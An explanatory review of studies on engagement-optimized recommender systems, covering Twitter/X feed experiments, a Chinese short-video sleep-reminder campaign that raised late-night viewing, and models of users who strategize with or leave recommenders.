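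Engagement is a reasonable target if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues give a loose bound on the loss in that case. If *p* never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best content holds the user for five items, the bound still allows a loss of 0.58 out of a possible 2.75.

A platform can't tell from session lengths alone which case it is in. If the average visit grows from 5 items to 6.5, *q* may have risen from 0.8 to about 0.85, which makes users happier, or *p* may have risen from 0 to 0.6. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after their sessions to check whether the longer ones were better, but the results could mislead. In the fixed-value feed at *p* = 0.7, their formulas give an average utility of −0.15 for ten-item sessions and 9.8 for forty-item sessions, because a very long session usually means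 that system 2 stayed interested. Long sessions would therefore look much better in the surveys, even though cutting *p* to 0.2 would shorten the average session and raise average utility from 0.17 to 2.25. It would be more direct to ask people how long they had meant to stay, since in the model the excess is exactly *p*/(1 − *p*).

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The model assumes that people's behaviour and their considered preferences differ. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on Twitter. Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did.

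In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the two sets shuffled together. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets they also rated how hostile the author was to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other.

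The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | | −0.17 |
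| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row is the most relevant to the user model. People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to their preferences, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep people coming back. Readers reported a little more happiness (0.12), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

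The chronological comparison controls for whom people follow, which earlier studies of emotional posts often did not, but the control is imperfect because the algorithm had already influenced whom they followed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), covered the same winter and also found that the algorithm selected more emotional tweets. The algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88% relative to the baseline, but amplification peaked at a moderate like rate, so it was not simply promoting the most popular tweets.

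Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, almost entirely because it removed tweets by the person's political opponents and attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without leaning further towards the person's own side. There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote, since each person had only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall.

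### Later experiments on X

The audit recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what 1,256 Americans saw on X during the summer of the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved the flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

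Participants who saw 91% fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys in the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by 5 in the second, but neither change in anger was detectable in the survey after the experiment.

Engagement did not change significantly in either group, which suggests that a platform watching its usual metrics could miss the effect on users' feelings. Piccardi and colleagues also conclude that any loss of engagement would be small, but the data are too noisy to support this. Participants with less hostile feeds liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74%. If real, these differences would be falls of 16% and 38%, which few companies would consider small.

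Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's own ranked and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of the two for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked feed became more engaged (by 0.14 standard deviations), and their views on policy and current events became more conservative (by 0.12). Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on either measure, possibly because they kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm.

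There was no significant effect on well-being in either direction. This fits the idea that engagement can rise without users being better off, but the survey asked about satisfaction with life, which a change of feed might barely affect even if it improved every visit. Hostility between the parties did not change either, in contrast with Piccardi's result. The two findings are compatible because Piccardi targeted hostile posts, while Gauthier replaced the whole feed. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found that a chronological feed reduced engagement without detectably changing polarization.

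In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 Americans in late 2024 about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed. Participants' own values correlated positively with the values in those posts (0.30) but negatively with the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

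Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly matched them at all, perhaps because people often reply to argue. For Democrats, the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative (−0.07). X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a few angry replies could lead the system to recommend more posts that provoke arguments. Facebook's thirty-point comments posed a similar problem. But the evidence for the mechanism is thin. The engagement data contain 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8% of them, as they did of engagement overall, the finding rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is still needed to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

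### What it costs to correct the feed

When a feed recommends content that someone regrets watching, they can try to correct it by ignoring that content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In the paper's model, a user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to start watching, their impulsive system 1 decides how long to continue, and the platform recommends whatever it predicts will keep people watching longest.

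Suppose everyone watches celebrity gossip for longer than science videos. Some users get more out of gossip, and there are enough of them that the platform shows gossip by default. Another user gets a reward of 8 from gossip and 10 from science. If she refuses the gossip, the platform learns what kind of user she is and shows her science from then on, but she gets nothing at that step. With a discount factor of γ, accepting gossip forever is worth 8/(1 − γ) and refusing it once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). She should refuse only if γ is greater than 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, the number of steps over which a person effectively plans:

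1/(1 − γ) > *r*(science) / (*r*(science) − *r*(gossip))

Here the right-hand side is 10/2 = 5. If gossip were worth 9.5 to her, the right-hand side would be 20. The closer the tempting content comes to being good enough, the more patience a user needs to get rid of it. A user without enough patience keeps watching gossip, and the platform treats this as confirmation that she likes it.

A button that takes a little effort to press can help, because she can then signal her preference without giving up all of the gossip. If people watch gossip for twice as long as science and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. X's "not interested" option is one such button. But Shirali assumes that the platform knows users' strategies and interprets their signals correctly. Milli and colleagues note that studies have found people often struggle to get recommendations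 that match their stated preferences, even with such controls.

### When the habit is learned

Kleinberg's user knows how much time system 1 will waste and stays away if the visit isn't worth it. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate users who have to learn this from experience. Each user scores an action by mixing two estimates:

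*Q* = β *Q*(planned) + (1 − β) *Q*(habitual)

The planned estimate comes from a model of what will happen next, and the habitual estimate comes from the rewards the action has brought before. When β is low, a user can keep choosing something that brings an immediate reward even though the consequences are bad. In the simulation, a short visit to social media has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long visits can lead to harmful after-effects.

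The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender maximized engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into compulsive use, while those for whom little of it was addictive gradually left. Few users of either type ended up alternating between social media and healthier activities.

Livella and colleagues then added a second module that earned a point when a user avoided content and lost one when a visit ran long. Compulsive use fell, but many users eventually gave up the platform. The results were more stable when the engagement module learned more slowly, and better still when every interaction updated both modules. Livella and colleagues report that this last version reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, but they describe the results in words and give no effect sizes. The after-effects and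 the 50% chance are also assumptions, so the simulation is not evidence of how common compulsive use is among real people.

### Survey answers and return visits

Nobody forces people to return to a platform, so return visits are some evidence that they benefit from it, but the benefit can be tiny. In Kleinberg's model, a user who returns must expect to gain something. Yet in the fixed-value feed at *p* = 0.7, the user keeps returning for a utility of 0.17 when a less moreish feed would offer 2.5. Return visits are even weaker evidence for Livella's users, who may return out of habit. They are still better evidence than time spent once a visit has begun, and Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the Twitter audit, describe a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses return visits to estimate people's reflective preferences.

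Stated preferences are also imperfect evidence of utility. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, since people don't always act on what they say and may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone might say in a survey that they want more science and less gossip because it sounds better. Sincere answers can cause problems too, as when Twitter users asked for posts that attacked their opponents. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference exposed people less to their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did, so the effect of asking people depends on what they are choosing between.

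Platforms can use both engagement and stated preferences to rank content. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention. Platforms still rely mainly on engagement, partly because companies that sell advertising want people to stay longer and partly because survey answers are much rarer than clicks. A platform that ranks by stated preference has to predict most of the answers with another model of its users, which can also be misspecified.

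## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Platforms concerned about overuse can also ask people to stop watching. YouTube had sent more than three billion such reminders by 2020, according to Fast Company Middle East, and TikTok introduced screen-time videos by popular creators that year. When a reminder appears as a video in the feed, the recommender learns from how people respond to it, as it does with other videos, though designers usually think of a reminder as a message to the viewer.

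The preprint *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which celebrities told users of a large Chinese short-video platform to go to bed. Late-night use increased, and Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders caused this by retraining the recommender.

### One boosted clip per person

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours on the app. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep.

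The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a constant to the ranking score of every reminder clip. The boost ended for each user after the system had served them one clip. It made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and clips could also reach anyone without it.

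Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who were active on the first day, half of them treated. At least one reminder reached 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group, so the boost changed exposure for about 16% of treated users. As a check, they compared treated and control users among the 68,520 people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Exposure and time spent on the app were almost the same in both groups, as expected if the boost worked only at night.

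### How long the increase lasted

During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the four in five users in the treatment group who never got a reminder.

The standard errors for these two figures are probably too small, because they appear to be calculated as if each user's eight days were independent observations. Someone who stays up on Monday is more likely to stay up on Tuesday. The weekly estimates avoid this problem by using one observation per user. The table gives the increases with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the weekly standard errors.

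| | Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) | 2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) |
| 1 week later | 6.9% (5.1 to 8.8) | 0.9% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| 4 weeks later | 4.9% (3.2 to 6.7) | 0.9% (0.0 to 1.9) |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) | 0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) |

Half of the effect on night use disappeared within a week, but the rest faded slowly and was still clear after two months. The effect on total use is much less certain after the campaign week and is no longer distinguishable from zero in weeks 7 and 8.

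The reminders may have worked as intended for some people. Among users who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the treated group spent about 2% less time on it at night than the control group, though this difference is only marginally significant.

### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it showed them little of that content and gathered little evidence of its mistake. The campaign acted as "forced exploration", giving the system data that its own policy would not have produced.

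Their formal model has a group of users whose ideal feed contains a share *θ* of celebrity-related content. The platform estimates this share as *m* and fills the feed accordingly. If the actual share is *λ*, the quality of the match is

*A* = 1 − (*θ* − *λ*)²

and time spent is *h*(*A*), where *h* rises with match quality at a constant or diminishing rate. The platform then learns from users' responses. On average, its estimate moves to

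*m*′ = (1 − *ω*) *m* + *ωθ*

where *ω*, between 0 and 1, is larger when the responses are more informative. Changing the feed has a cost, which stands for retraining, engineering work and internal approval. The platform therefore acts only if its estimate has moved by more than a threshold Δ. Smaller movements fall in what Luo and colleagues call the inaction zone.

Suppose that users want 50% celebrity content, the platform shows 20%, and Δ is 0.1. In a normal week with *ω* = 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.23, and the platform leaves the feed alone. If the campaign raises *ω* to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.35, and the platform changes the feed to match. If time spent equals match quality, it rises from 0.91 to 0.9775, a 7% gain that continues after the boost ends.

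This problem differs from misspecification because the platform's user model has a correct setting (*m* = 0.5) and would reach it with more data. The policy does not collect that data. The campaign's designers made a different mistake if they expected the clips to affect viewers without changing the recommender.

A similar trap exists for "greedy" bandit algorithms, which always play the option that looks best so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) recounts the classic example, in which the algorithm tries two options once each. If the better one happens to pay 0 and the worse one pays 1, the algorithm never tries the better one again. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy algorithm can also get stuck on a "decoy", an option whose real payoffs fit a false account of the other options. The algorithm keeps choosing the decoy because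 the payoffs it sees keep fitting that account.

The inaction zone is easier to escape than these traps. If every normal week in the example added the same amount of evidence and the platform kept all of it, the estimate would cross the threshold in the fifth week even without a campaign. The formal model has only one round of learning, so it excludes this gradual escape. Users would stay in the zone indefinitely only if normal use revealed almost nothing about their interest. But the average control user got about eight celebrity videos a day and played three of them, so the platform had plenty of relevant data.

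### Four propositions and their tests

Under Proposition 1, normal data leave the feed in the example unchanged if *ω*|*θ* − *m*| is at most Δ, and campaign data change it if their larger *ω* raises this product above Δ. Luo and colleagues could not observe the platform's estimates or its threshold, so they looked for changes in the feed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in treated users' recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, the share of anime was 2.5% higher, and the share of car videos was 1.8% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most, which fits the theory. However, people may watch different things late at night than earlier in the day, so a rise in night viewing could shift these shares even if the recommender had learned nothing.

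According to Proposition 2, if the platform underestimates interest and the boost does not overshoot, use rises during the campaign. It stays higher afterwards if the campaign data push the estimate out of the inaction zone and normal data would not have done so. Both increases occurred, but in the model the first comes entirely from the extra celebrity content on the screen, which here was a single clip. At 400 videos a day, that is about one video in 3,200 over the eight days. In the example above, adding that much celebrity content would raise use by 0.02%. Most of the increase in the campaign week must therefore have another cause, such as the recommender learning within days.

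Proposition 3 gives the condition under which limited space in the feed leads people to watch less of everything else even though their total viewing rises. Because this condition may not hold, either result would be compatible with the proposition. In practice, treated users played more videos in most categories, while many categories unrelated to celebrities lost share.

According to Proposition 4, the platform is more likely to update when its error is larger, the campaign data are more informative and updating takes fewer resources. Luo and colleagues could not measure the error, so they divided users into fifths by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them before the campaign. They expected the largest response from users with moderate exposure, reasoning that the platform's estimates for the others were already fairly certain. Celebrity content's share of recommendations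 changed by −0.05% in the top fifth, 1.13% in the second, 1.71% in the third and 0.62% in each of the bottom two. None of the differences from the top fifth is statistically significant. The test also uses data from the campaign week, although the proposition is about what happens afterwards.

### What the clip would have to do

If the boost affected only people whose exposure it changed, about 16% of the treatment group accounted for the whole increase. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's night use rose by 92.85%. That percentage is too high because it compares their increase with the average night use of all users, including the third who were never on the app at night and whom the boost could not reach.

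To correct for this, suppose the average control user spends 100 units of time on the app at night. The treatment group then averages 114.75. Dividing the extra 14.75 among 16.22% of the group gives each of them 91 more units. Since 34% of users had no night use, the others averaged 100/0.66, or about 152 units. An increase of 91 from 152 is 60%.

The true figure is probably lower still, because people who were up more often had more chances to be affected by the boost. At the extreme, if this 16% did all of the night viewing, their baseline would be 617 units and their increase just under 15%. The likely range is therefore 15% to 60%. The same correction lowers the estimated increase in their total use from 13.5% to about 11%.

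A 2.18% increase on 1.8 hours is 2.4 minutes a day per treated user, or about 14.5 minutes a day for each person whose exposure changed. Over eight days, a clip lasting less than half a minute added almost two hours of viewing for each of those people.

A trial on Facebook's video service suggests how unusual this is. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) tested exploratory videos from creators who were new to the viewer. For four weeks, these made up about 6% of what people saw, nearly 200 times the share of one clip in 3,200. Showing the videos without training the recommender on the responses reduced engagement by 0.53%. Training on the responses without showing the videos increased it by 0.28%, and doing both had no significant effect on how much people watched. Other platforms have had similar results. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) write that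 ordinary tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement.

An effect this large is also hard to explain with the formal model. For any *h* it allows, a perfect feed can raise use by at most *d*²/(1 − *d*²), where *d* is the gap between *θ* and *m*. A gain of 11% requires a gap of about 0.32, so someone whose feed was 2% celebrity content would have to want about 34%. Yet celebrity content's share of recommendations was only 0.58% higher in the treatment group after the campaign. If that change came entirely from the 16%, their share rose from roughly 2.0% to 2.1%. Luo and colleagues' category also includes content close to the celebrity clips, which would make the required gap more believable, but they do not fit the model to the data.

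Both groups use the same recommender, so what it learns from other users cannot easily explain the difference between them either. The difference has to come from each person's own viewing record. One clip could still have a large effect if it started a feedback loop. A few more minutes of viewing that night would give the system more data, which would improve its recommendations and keep the person watching longer the next night. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure each step.

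### Novelty, persuasion and habit

Luo and colleagues reject novelty and persuasion as the main causes because those effects should be brief and stay close to the clips. The pattern over time is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the effect on night use halved in a week. Novelty could explain much of the effect in the first week, and something else could explain the rest.

Some viewers may have stayed up because they disliked being told to stop. In *Addressing excessive social media use*, Hu and Wang (2025) surveyed 242 users of the video app Douyin, most of them young adults, about its reminders to take a break. Each person saw one example, either a celebrity video or a text message on a scenic screen. People who found the reminders more intrusive reported more anger and resistance, and were less likely to comply. The survey cannot establish that the reminders caused defiance, and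 irritation with one clip is unlikely to last eight weeks.

Persuasion could last longer if the clips worked as advertisements for celebrities or for the platform. Treated users became more likely to watch the videos they were offered in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly larger in categories related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence against celebrity advertising and for better matching within categories. They also found no effect on live-stream viewing, which they would expect to rise if people had come to like the whole app more. But the weekly data are compatible with a change in live viewing between a 2% fall and a 3% rise, which includes an increase as large as the one in total use.

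Habit is harder to rule out. The Hamilton Project describes an experiment in which people who reduced their social media use found it easier to use less the next day. Similarly, one late night may lead to another. Luo and colleagues object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not change the mix of categories. But if people watch a different mix at night, a habit of staying up would change the overall mix too.

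Even clear evidence that the feed had changed would not show that the system discovered an existing taste, because the clip might have created a new interest that the recommender then followed. Views of a boosted clip also partly reflect the platform's actions, as purchases of a recommended product do. A fan of the singer and someone taking the advice may both watch the reminder to the end, producing the same watch time.

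A trial designed like Facebook's could separate some of these explanations. The platform would show the reminders to two groups and exclude one group's responses to the clips from training. If night use rose equally in both, the recommender's learning from those responses would not be the cause.

### Data shared between the groups

The recommender trains on data from treated and control users together, so the campaign may also have changed what control users saw. Luo and colleagues argue that any such spillover would move both groups in the same direction and shrink the difference between them. They therefore call their estimates lower bounds.

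Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found evidence of this kind of spillover in a test that promoted recent content in some countries. The more a control country's viewing overlapped with that of treated countries, the more its users engaged with the promoted content. The estimates in the sleep experiment are lower bounds only if the shared data increased control users' viewing. If the data led the system to show celebrity videos to control users who did not want them, those users might have watched less, and the estimates would be too high. Either bias is probably small, because only a tenth of users were treated and each of them received at most one boosted clip.

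Giving each group its own training data would prevent the spillover, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this has drawbacks. Brennan and colleagues point out that both algorithms perform worse with less data, and the smaller group's algorithm may be affected more.

### Better matches or lost sleep

The campaign failed to reduce late-night use, but whether it harmed people is less clear. If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, treated users got videos that suited them better, and some may have been glad of the extra time. Others may have enjoyed each video but regretted staying up. Engagement data alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the experiment measured neither sleep nor satisfaction. Lost sleep is a reasonable concern, because research by Uttara Ananthakrishnan, described by the University of Washington's Foster School of Business,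 linked adopting TikTok to more screen time and less sleep.

Reminders do not always backfire. In an experiment with young people, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting social media habits* (2025) found that interventions from a separate app reduced social media use in the late evening and gave participants nearly 16 more minutes of uninterrupted time at night. These prompts came from outside the feed, so the recommender did not treat them as videos to rank and learn from. This may be why they worked, but the study did not compare prompts inside and outside a feed.

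Hickman, Hoong and Tang (2022) registered a trial, *Self-control and Uninstallment*, planned for 10 million users of a large Chinese video platform. Pop-ups would invite users to set a bedtime reminder or a break alarm. The trial would record the time between people's last use at night and their first in the morning, and compare how long they used the app with how long they wanted to use it. The registry entry lists no results.

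## Users who adapt to the system or leave it

Recommenders are usually designed as if a person will like a song with the same probability no matter which algorithm suggested it. But many people know that their actions affect what they see next. A listener may skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want a week of similar ones, and the system will record the skip as dislike. She knows what she wants and picks the signal most likely to get it, unlike Kleinberg's users, who are torn between impulse and judgment. Other people leave a feed that doesn't suit them, and the system stops receiving data about their tastes.

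### A game between a viewer and a film service

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models adaptation as a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm and a list of user models, each of which gives the probability of every response to every item. The user knows both and chooses a strategy, which is a rule for responding to items. At each step the platform recommends an item, the user responds, and both receive a payoff. The platform then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which model describes her. It multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to her response, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

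Even if the platform is misspecified, its beliefs may settle on the models that come closest to fitting the user's behaviour. A set of models is "globally stable" if the platform ends up putting all its probability on models in that set, whatever its initial beliefs, as long as they ruled out no model.

A naive user takes the highest immediate payoff at every step. A strategic user works out what the platform would eventually believe under each strategy, and picks the strategy with the best long-run payoff after subtracting the effort of departing from naive behaviour. If the platform could settle on several models, she plans for the one that is worst for her.

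Cen and colleagues illustrate this with a film service that models three kinds of user: those who like only horror, only comedy, or both. It recommends films in proportion to their predicted chance of a click, plus an occasional film at random. Suppose it has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and in its models, people click on 60% of the films in a genre they like. One viewer likes 60 of the horror films and 40 of the comedies.

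If she is naive, she clicks on every film she likes. Her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only model, which gave that click a probability of zero, and her first click on a horror film rules out the comedy-only model. The service then treats her as liking both genres equally, and she likes 50% of what it shows her.

If she is strategic, she ignores every comedy. The probability that she ignores a given comedy is 1 under the horror-only model and 0.4 under the model of someone who likes both, so each ignored comedy multiplies the odds in favour of horror-only by 2.5. After ten, the odds have risen by a factor of about 9,500. Her feed becomes almost all horror, and she likes 60% of it.

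The service gains too, because it earns a payoff from each click and she now clicks more often. Its list has no model for someone who likes a fair number of comedies but more horror films, and her strategy compensates for the missing model. Cen and colleagues prove that, as long as the algorithm stays the same, strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff in this example, or in any setting where the platform and user have identical payoffs.

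### Predictions about a different algorithm

Suppose the service considers using an algorithm that almost never shows films it classifies as toxic. These include 60 horror films, 50 of which the viewer likes, and 50 comedies, none of which she likes. That leaves 40 horror films, 10 of which she likes, and 50 comedies, 40 of which she likes.

According to the service's data, she clicks on 60% of horror films and never on comedies. The service therefore predicts that her click rate will fall slightly but stay just under 60%, since a few more of its random films will be comedies. But under the new algorithm her best strategy is to ignore horror and click only on comedies, which raises her click rate to 80%. A service that trusted its prediction would reject a change that benefits both it and the user. Cen and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for any division of the catalogue into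 two genres with at least four films each.

The result treats the two algorithms as separate games, so it assumes that the service starts learning afresh. If the service kept the old clicks, the comedy-only model would still be ruled out. The viewer could then do no better than click on everything she likes, and her click rate would be 56%.

A longer list of user models does not solve the problem. Even if the list contains a near match for every possible way of responding to items, and the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one, the prediction can be wrong by nearly the largest possible amount. This is a worst case, in which the new algorithm and the user's payoffs are chosen to make the error large. The error is possible because the user's response depends on the algorithm, and a model that predicts responses from items alone cannot represent that dependence.

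A longer list of models can even reduce the platform's payoff. A new model may fit the viewer's strategic clicks better than the horror-only model does, but lead to a feed she likes less. She will then change her strategy, possibly to one with fewer clicks.

A platform might instead rely on a signal that people don't think to control, such as how long they look at a post. Cen and colleagues expect users to find out and start controlling that too. They recommend algorithms that give people no reason to strategize, and suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. They assume in their model that users know exactly how the platform works, which real users do not. The researchers think imperfect knowledge would make the problems worse, but they leave that case to later work.

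### What people do when told how a player learns

To test whether real people behave this way, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and ran an experiment with 750 participants. They told half to expect personalized recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's musical preferences.

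All participants first listened as they would on their usual music service. For a second session, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns. One described it as relying mainly on likes and dislikes, and another as relying mainly on listening time. The researchers controlled which songs the player recommended, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

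Participants who read that likes and dislikes were most important used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that listening time was. The descriptions also affected how much people's listening time varied from song to song. Less active participants changed their behavior too, and so did older people.

People might press a button more often just because the instructions mention it. Comparing the two incentive groups helps test this, because both read the same descriptions but only one was promised recommendations. The groups behaved differently on almost every measure, and Cen and colleagues conclude that a wish to please the researchers was not the main cause. The promise of recommendations could also have made people pay more attention, but that would not explain why their behaviour depended on the description.

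In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they strategize on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore content they like so they won't get too much of it. Others use private browsing or keep separate accounts for different moods.

The experiment was short and could not measure how much strategizing distorts a working platform's data. Still, a recommender that counts likes would wrongly treat a change of this size as a change in taste. X's published weights give its users much the same kind of information these participants received.

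### Ratings that help someone else

People also try to change what others see. On TikTok, groups of readers have encouraged one another to engage with books by authors from marginalized groups, because they believe the algorithm suppresses these books. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *User Altruism in Recommendation Systems*, prove that honest ratings can leave a minority with poor recommendations, and that coordinated false ratings can fix this.

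The recommender starts with the full table of ratings and simplifies it using singular value decomposition, which splits the table into patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its strength. The recommender discards every pattern whose singular value is at or below a threshold, rebuilds the table from the rest, and recommends each person's top item. If several items tie, it picks the most popular.

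An invented table with five readers and two books shows the problem. The last column shows the niche book's ratings after readers 1 and 2, who have no interest in the book, agree to rate it 4.

| Reader | Popular book | Niche book, honest | Niche book, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When readers rate honestly, none of them rates both books highly, so each book forms its own pattern. The singular values are √(4 × 5²) = 10 for the popular book and 5 for the niche one. If the threshold is 5.5, the recommender discards the niche pattern and estimates that reader 5 would rate both books 0. It breaks the tie by recommending the popular book, which she doesn't want.

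With the coordinated ratings, the singular values are 11.1 and 5.75, both above the threshold, so the recommender keeps the whole table. Reader 5 gets her book, and readers 1 and 2 still get the popular one because they rated it higher.

The help fails if too many readers join in. With three, the second singular value falls back to 5.0, and with all four, it falls to 3.8. In both cases reader 5 gets the popular book again. When everyone who likes the popular book also rates the niche one highly, the two books look like parts of a single taste, and one pattern is enough to describe nearly everybody.

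The general proof covers tables in which majority and minority readers like separate sets of items. When everyone rates honestly, the system fails the whole minority if every majority pattern is stronger than the strongest minority pattern and the threshold lies in between. Coordinated ratings are certain to help people who like only the boosted item if the false rating is lower than every majority reader's top rating and a further condition holds. This condition requires the helpers' favourites to be spread over several popular items, so the guarantee doesn't cover the small table, where direct calculation shows that two helpers are enough.

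Fedorova and colleagues also simulated the strategy on book reviews from the website Goodreads, with romance readers reviewing extra books from a less popular genre. Some minority groups got recommendations worth up to 15 times as much to them, and total welfare rose by 8% to 10%. When a third of the romance readers took part, readers of the boosted genre were among those who gained. When half took part, other minority groups gained, but readers of the boosted genre gained little. The small table suggests that this is because too many helpers can obscure the taste they are trying to show the system.

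The gains hold only for a narrow range of thresholds. When a third of romance readers boosted children's books, the threshold had to be between 4,948 and 4,976. Real users would not know a platform's threshold, though the proof allows for some error in the helpers' information. The paper also finds that the platform's engagement rises, but this follows from defining engagement as the sum of all ratings, including the false ones.

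### Ignoring recommendations to protect a taste

Some users may ignore recommendations because they don't want their views to change. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) represents a user's opinion as a number *x* between −1 and 1. If the user clicks on a recommendation *u*, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and *u*. If she doesn't click, *u* drops out of the average.

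Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Someone who starts firmly against a proposal (*x* = −1) keeps getting articles in favour of it (*u* = 1). If she reads them all, her opinion settles where

*x* = 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2*x* + 0.5 × 1

which gives *x* = 0.25, so she ends up mildly in favour. If she gradually stops reading the articles, her opinion returns to −1. She can also cut back only when her opinion has moved further than she is willing to accept, and so keep using the platform while limiting the change.

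Her opinion returns because the model includes a permanent pull towards her original view. In Lankireddy's bandit model, which has no such pull, ignoring recommendations would stop her opinion from drifting further but would not bring it back. The proof also assumes that the platform keeps recommending the same thing however often she refuses it, whereas a real recommender would probably recommend something else.

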